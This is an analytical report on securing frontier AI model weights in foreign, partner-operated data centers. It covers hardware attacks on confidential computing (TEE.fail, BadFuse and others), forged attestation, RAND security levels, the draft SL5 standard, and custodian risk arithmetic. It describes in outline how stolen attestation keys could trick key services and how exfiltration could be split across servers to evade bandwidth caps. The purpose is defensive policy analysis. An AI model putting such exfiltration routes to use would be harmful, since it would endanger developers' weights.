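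| Attack | Hardware tested | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under €50 | Data from protected memory | KU Leuven |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical access | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, within 45 minutes | SecurityWeek and SC Media |
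| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Chuang and colleagues |
| BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on Milan processors | Control of the server's software only | No special equipment | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys | Shen and Qin |

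TEE.fail is more worrying for AI developers than the other two physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, because it affects the kind of processor that sits next to current GPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists only the company's third-generation Xeon processors as affected by Battering RAM and WireTap, but lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a description of TEE.fail as taking three minutes.

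### What a stolen attestation key is worth

None of the four teams read a model's weights out of a GPU. An attacker with a working attestation key may not need to, because they can use it to forge the attestation that the developer's key service relies on. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected.

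Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads, including the front end of a language model, without any protection. They still passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

In a partner-operated region, a forged attestation could lead the developer to send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. The weights would be readable there, and the developer's log would show what looked like a normal key release. One compromised processor might be enough, even if the partner guarded every other server well.

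In these laboratory tests, the researchers worked on their own machines, without guards, cameras or colleagues walking past. They also didn't attack a complete system that serves a frontier model, where the developer might add other checks. One earlier attack did target weights directly. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, the 2024 attack HyperTheft extracted a model's weights by analysing encrypted data. That approach seems less suited to a model held mostly in GPU memory, which is much harder to probe.

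Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail each needed less than $1,000 worth of equipment, although projects that rely on this hardware protection have often argued, according to Chuang and colleagues, that physical attacks need a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Protection against physical attacks therefore depends mainly on who can get to the machines.

### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

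Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said it plans no fix for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

According to Chuang and colleagues, the chip makers designed this protection for data centers and rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. Intel's earlier version for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 megabytes. To cover up to a terabyte in the server version, Intel gave up some of the stronger guarantees. One result is that the same data at the same place in memory always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can tell when a value repeats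 there.

Intel has indicated that an update can't change this, because the encryption is built into the chip. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Flaws in software are easier to repair, and AMD has issued updates for many of them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access and that the company considers out of scope. So "out of scope" means that AMD doesn't promise a fix, but whether it issues one seems to depend on whether an update can solve the problem.

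BadFuse may be impossible to fix on the affected chips. AMD published a security brief about the flaw behind its first stage, but someone who has extracted a chip's root secret can forge statements for any firmware version, including later ones. Shen and Qin's suggested fixes for the second stage mostly involve hardware changes. A developer can avoid this particular attack by refusing to release keys to Milan processors.

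Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider and mainly fears hackers, but it's harder to reconcile with how the industry describes the technology. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential computing secures software from "the owner/operators of the systems". KU Leuven names maintenance staff among the people who could carry out the Battering RAM attack, and says they could do it without leaving a trace. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", but a developer in a partner-operated region would be using the technology because it didn't fully trust the operator.

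### Who has both kinds of access

At least two of the physical attacks also require control of the server's software. AMD describes the Battering RAM attacker as privileged, and TEE.fail required modifying the operating system. How a region divides physical access and software control is therefore very important.

S3NS operates both the cloud software and the data centers, and 21Vianet appears to do the same. At either company, a technician and an administrator working together, or one employee with both jobs, could have all the access needed to get the weights. A host state that wanted them would have to order only one company to cooperate.

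At Stargate UAE, G42 controls the building, while OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate the machines. If OpenAI and Oracle do run the servers' basic software, a G42 technician would need an accomplice at one of those companies or a way to hack in, which would make the arrangement safer than the ownership of the building suggests. That advantage disappears if G42's staff also manage the software.

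By contrast, a partner's administrator could carry out BadFuse without entering the building, so guards at the server hall would not stop it.

The same weaknesses apply when the operator itself seeks protection. For example, Core42's encrypted Azure service uses confidential computing to keep Emirati data from Microsoft, whose staff presumably control the servers' software but not the building.

### Defences that already exist

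A developer can limit which chips receive its keys. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a processor is in a secure location, or approving individual processors in advance. When they wrote, some cryptocurrency projects were already adopting these measures.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) presents a working prototype in which the organisation that manages a server issues a certificate for the unique identifier of the server's processor, and the key service checks that the identifier in the attestation matches. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel already ships a similar feature for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud providers.

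These certificates would stop a thief who had extracted a key from a processor bought elsewhere. They protect much less against the operating partner, because they prove that a server belongs to that partner, the company the developer is worried about. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines and leaves defending against them to the organisation.

A developer could adapt the idea by issuing the certificates itself, and only for servers its own staff had inspected and sealed. An attacker would then have to compromise one of those servers. The developer would still need someone to check the seals, and have to reinspect the server after every repair that replaced a processor.

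### Hardware that is still a proposal

Better tamper protection would secure a server even when nobody trustworthy is on site. Such hardware exists for small secrets, as in Apple's key modules in Guizhou, although their strength against the Chinese authorities is disputed. Nobody seems to sell an equivalent for the GPUs that run large models.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights. It covers staff and buildings as well as hardware. Under the draft, an AI chip would need tamper protection around its processing cores and memory, where the weights are readable. The chip would also need to be able to refuse access to its memory without relying on the host processor.

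Leaving the host processor out of the trusted system would close the route that TEE.fail used to get around NVIDIA's protection. Thiergart and colleagues say NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host processor for memory isolation and for checking code. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not trust the host processor, as a promising alternative. Chip features take years to develop, so AI developers that want them need to influence the chip makers early.

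A chip that controlled its own memory would also need to control what programs do in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might extract the weights by combining several individually approved operations. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical change, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and perform all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant device. It would have no operating system and would accept only a small set of requests, mainly to run the model. The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once, separate from the prompts and answers. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secrets.

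An operating partner could then run the service without being able to read the weights, even if it had the device on a workbench. The device's simple design would also make it easier to verify mathematically than an ordinary GPU with its layers of software.

Existing tamper-resistant modules contain fairly simple chips, but this one would have to contain the equivalent of a GPU and aim to lose less than 10% of its performance. A model as large as Kimi K3 wouldn't fit on one GPU, so several modules would need to work together over protected links. Gekker and colleagues cite firms that expect protection against the most capable states to take between 18 months and four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years from production.

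The module also wouldn't settle who controls the keys. Gekker and colleagues note that current systems leave much of this to the chip maker and that a secure weight module might need a different arrangement. A European ministry might object if only an American company could authorise updates, while an American developer would object to leaving that power with the local operator. The module couldn't stop anyone from training an imitation on a model's answers either, though any customer can attempt that without the operator's help.

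RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design that protects the whole building as a unit. The design divides the site into separate zones and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and communication rules that engineers have mathematically proved correct. It aims to protect trained models, including their weights, against the most advanced states.

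RAND says that companies could build such a site today with proven technology, which makes it closer to deployment than the secure weight module. But it is still a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step.

The design's restrictions would rule it out for most partner-operated regions. Its software is fixed and its outside connections are limited, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. By contrast, Google sends S3NS changes to about five million software components a year. A government might accept the restrictions for one important model. The developer and the host state would then have to agree on who enforces the site's limits on physical access, because if the operating partner employed the guards, the developer would again have to trust the partner to keep its own staff out.

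## Threat assessments and security standards for model weights

How well a region must protect a model's weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a commonly used scale that matches five security levels to five kinds of attacker. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, ordinary data center standards don't define weights as critical data. The paper finds that AI developers and data center operators either treat their sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls.

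### RAND's five security levels

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guarded data centers; keys in a key-management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider threat programme |
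| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone on site |

A region needs SL3, the lowest level that covers insiders, to protect against a dishonest administrator acting alone at an operating partner. If a capable state recruited the administrator, the region would need SL4 or SL5, depending on how much effort the state would make. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

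RAND's security-level scale is poorly suited to judging the threat from a host state, because most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A host state can openly send officials with a legal order. A data center in Abu Dhabi might therefore reach SL4 against Chinese hackers and still offer little protection against the Emirati government. A developer should ask for two assessments of a region, one for outside attackers and one for the host state.

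### The draft SL5 standard

The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets specific rules for the top level, SL5. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

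They mainly envisage a developer using the model for its own research, so their protected network has no outside connections. A partner-operated region that serves customers over the internet could not comply. An isolated cloud for a ministry might come closer, but every office where officials used the model would also have to be a hardened room.

A developer could still use individual rules from the draft in its contract with an operating partner. It would have to decide which party carries out each one, because the draft is written for a single organisation that both owns the weights and runs the site.

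### Vetting and the two-person rule

The draft sorts staff into five tiers, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two tiers, the employer also interviews the candidate and their referees. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts.

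The operating partner would have to do most of this because it employs the administrators. The draft names no outside body to verify the results, so the developer would need a contractual right to check them, and local privacy law might limit what the developer could see. The foreign-contact rule would also work strangely abroad, because a French administrator's foreign contacts would include the American developer but not the French intelligence service.

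Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to resist the most capable states, and suggest that governments may have to help. In a partner-operated region, the government with the best records on the staff is the host state, which may be the one the developer is worried about. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard.

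Two people must approve each sensitive operation on weights or keys, and at least one must be a top-tier custodian. Two authorised people must also be present in the protected area at all times. Anyone below the top tier, including a vendor's engineer, needs a top-tier escort throughout the visit.

The partner would supply these people unless the developer posted its own staff to the site. Two of the partner's technicians under the same manager would satisfy the rule, though that manager could defeat it with one order. The draft suggests splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. If the developer held one share of the secret, it could verify every approval by participating in it.

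### Accreditation of the building

The draft bases its building rules on those for rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. The protected area needs continuous walls, floor and ceiling; shielding against radio leaks; and interlocking doors that control staff access. It should have no windows unless safety codes require them.

The facility owner would have to meet these rules, preferably before construction, because Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the measures that need years of planning. This could be a problem at Stargate UAE, where the first two buildings are already finished.

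The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. In a partner-operated region, that person could work for the partner or the facility owner, and then the company under scrutiny would be certifying itself. The draft lists the value of self-certification as an open question even for a developer's own buildings. A developer renting space should insist that its own security chief sign the certificate and be able to withdraw it after a later inspection.

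### Isolated enclaves and bandwidth limits

Inside the protected network, the weights sit in smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves. An enclave may run only software that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Each enclave stays within one building and has no direct network connection to other enclaves. Moving a large model between enclaves would require someone to carry it on an encrypted drive.

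The developer would test and sign the software that runs the model, and the partner would have to give up the ability to install anything else on those machines. Vendors update their cloud software constantly, so the enclave would have to contain only a small part of the platform. The developer could use attestation to verify remotely what was running, although researchers have found hardware weaknesses that limit how far it can be trusted.

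The draft also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a limit that leaves room for the answers can make copying the weights impractically slow. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify what the limit should be.

Suppose a server running Kimi K3 produces 50 tokens a second for each of 100 users. At four bytes per token, that comes to 160 kilobits a second. If the hardware capped the server's output at this rate, sending the 1,560.94-gigabyte weight file would take about two and a half years.

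A region with 500 such servers, the upper estimate for Delos Cloud's planned chips, would need 80 megabits a second in total. Someone who controlled all of them could send a different piece of the file from each and, using only a tenth of the total allowance, finish in about 18 days. The limit works much better against a hacker on one server than against an operating partner that runs them all.

The partner or facility owner would have to install the limiting hardware. The developer could verify it by trying to move dummy files out, since the draft requires regular exfiltration tests. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful, and others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

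### What developers promise about cloud hosts

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will manage severe risks, including the theft of weights. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include G42 and Microsoft, which may also hold other developers' weights.

These frameworks are mostly too vague for an outsider to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover all kinds of risk, so they are only indirect evidence about cloud hosts.

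A framework can have some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but they say it's unclear what counts as a violation. A precise promise about hosts would therefore expose a developer to more legal risk than a vague one.

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, a set of safeguards for its more capable models, Anthropic says that partners hosting the models "must implement equivalent security controls". The controls it lists include audit logs, penetration tests, protections against insiders and approval for access. The list doesn't mention a partner's subcontractors, such as a facility owner's repair staff, or explain who checks that the controls are equivalent.

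Anthropic also described two controls of its own that resemble the SL5 rules. An employee who needs access to weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Preliminary bandwidth limits restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold weights. The company hoped to lower these limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy a model before someone noticed.

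Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop a state that specifically targets the company, an insider working for a state, or a "sophisticated insider". A footnote defines the last group as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Before May 14, 2025, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

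### Whether a host's staff are insiders

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in late 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and its models ran in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers.

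Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky later said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy was worded more broadly.

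Habryka's personal guess was that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. The argument about wording is more useful because it shows that even people at Anthropic weren't sure whom the exclusion covered.

The question of who counts as a sophisticated insider would be more pressing in a partner-operated region. If the partner's administrators qualify, Anthropic's promise of protection doesn't cover them. Otherwise, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from a company whose staff can open the servers, which would be very hard with current hardware. The promise probably wouldn't cover an administrator recruited by the host state in either case.

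Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.3 by May, so the 2025 exclusion may not apply in the same form. When reading a developer's current framework, it helps to check how it defines an insider before looking at its list of controls. Most risk management of this kind is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a developer can also change that definition.

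### How the risk grows with the number of custodians

A simple calculation shows what extra custodians do to the risk. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that any one custodian could leak the weights, that each has the same chance *p* of a compromise in a given year, and that the compromises are independent. With *k* custodians, the chance of at least one compromise is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

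If *p* is 1%, the chance is 1.99% a year when the only custodians are the developer and a cloud company that runs its own buildings. It rises to 3.94% when the custodians are the developer, a technology vendor, an operating partner and a facility owner. One careless custodian would raise it more than the two extra ones do. If the operating partner's chance were 5% and the others' stayed at 1%, the total would be 7.8%.

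The developer's ability to detect a compromise also matters. Suppose it detects 80% of compromises at custodians whose logs it reads and none at the others. If it reads the logs of only two of the four custodians, its chance of detecting a given compromise falls from 80% to 40%.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a compromise | Yearly chance of one that the developer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two custodians, developer reads both logs | 1.99% | 0.40% |
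| Four custodians, developer reads all four logs | 3.94% | 0.80% |
| Four custodians, developer reads two logs | 3.94% | 2.38% |

Going from two custodians to four roughly doubles the chance of a compromise. If the developer can't read the new custodians' logs, the chance of a compromise that it misses rises sixfold. The real increase could be larger, because a thief who knew which custodians had logs that no outsider was reading would target them.

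Splitting control helps a great deal if the custodians are independent. If copying the weights required help from two of the four, the yearly chance that at least two were compromised would be 0.06%.

Custodians that share a host state are not independent. Suppose the operating partner and the facility owner are in the same country, and a single government order would compromise both. Each still has a 1% chance of compromise, but they are always compromised together. The chance that at least one of the four custodians is compromised falls slightly, to 2.97%, but the chance that at least two are compromised rises about 17-fold, from 0.06% to 1.01%. A two-person rule therefore gives much less protection if both people answer to the same government, so the second approval should come from a custodian in another country.

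### Whether to host weights abroad

American policy experts disagree about whether frontier weights should be kept abroad at all. Lennart Heim of RAND, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and their co-authors warned in the CSIS paper on the UAE that keeping weights abroad makes theft more likely. The calculation above supports their warning when a foreign site adds custodians whom the developer can't monitor, but less so if an American company runs the site much as it runs its sites at home.

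Microsoft and US officials who favour the Gulf projects argue that American-operated sites with security conditions keep local partners away from Chinese suppliers. They say that if Washington refused to cooperate, a company like G42 could buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose the business and its influence over security. G42's removal of Huawei equipment is some evidence that US pressure works.

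But the argument depends on the conditions lasting, and the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on chips for the UAE in July 2026. The argument also has little bearing on the security of weights, because a partner could buy nothing from China and still have an administrator who would copy a model for the host state.

Both sides could be right, because they are mostly weighing different things. The US government might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of theft in return for a close ally that uses American technology. The developer would lose its most valuable asset in a theft and get only a small part of the diplomatic benefit, so it has good reason to demand stricter conditions than the government does.

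Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) takes a third position, arguing for deciding case by case which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It says the risks vary with who operates the site, what runs there and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States.

Brookings also worries that, because data centers are expensive to move, a host state could gain influence over American decisions once enough of the industry relied on its sites. A developer could then keep weights in a region even after the operating partner had broken its promises, because leaving would cut off too many customers.

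This is the most practical of the three positions, but it's still a plan for further research. Brookings expected to develop a framework for comparing cases over the following nine months. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is funding the project, and Google would benefit from rules that allowed some foreign hosting.

Separating training from inference also gives weights only limited protection. A training site holds extra secrets, such as training data and unfinished models, but a site that only answers customers' questions still needs a full copy of the finished weights, which a thief can copy. A developer can reduce the risk more by choosing which models to send to a site. OpenAI's decision to leave its newer models out of UAE inference residency, for example, limited what a thief could get there.

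### What experts can judge without incident data

There are few known cases from which to estimate these risks. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, or arguably two, and cites incidents involving Meta and Mistral. Both companies had already shared their models with outsiders. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These cases suggest that outside recipients are a risk, but neither involved a cloud operator or a closely guarded model.

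RAND therefore relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and two were specialists in insider threats. The study gave each of 38 ways of stealing weights a score from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. Most experts commented on fewer than half of these methods, and the published scores are rough averages of their opinions.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. They also agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that confidential computing would be a major improvement. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of staff, the attack routes most relevant to an operating partner. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against the most capable states, while others thought no system would seriously slow them down.

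The experts' judgement is good evidence that an attack route exists and needs a defence. RAND included most methods only after finding a real attack that used them, and strong protection against one method doesn't compensate for leaving another undefended. Known attacks probably understate the danger, since many of the national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of never became public.

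A developer can't use the scores to estimate how likely a particular partner is to leak its model. The scores are based on an average technology company with only SL1 security, so they don't apply to a region with better or different controls. With four custodians, the total yearly risk of compromise is about 0.4% if each one's risk is 0.1%, and 34% if each one's risk is 10%. Many developers would accept a 0.4% risk and none should accept 34%, but no published evidence shows which is closer for 21Vianet, S3NS or G42.
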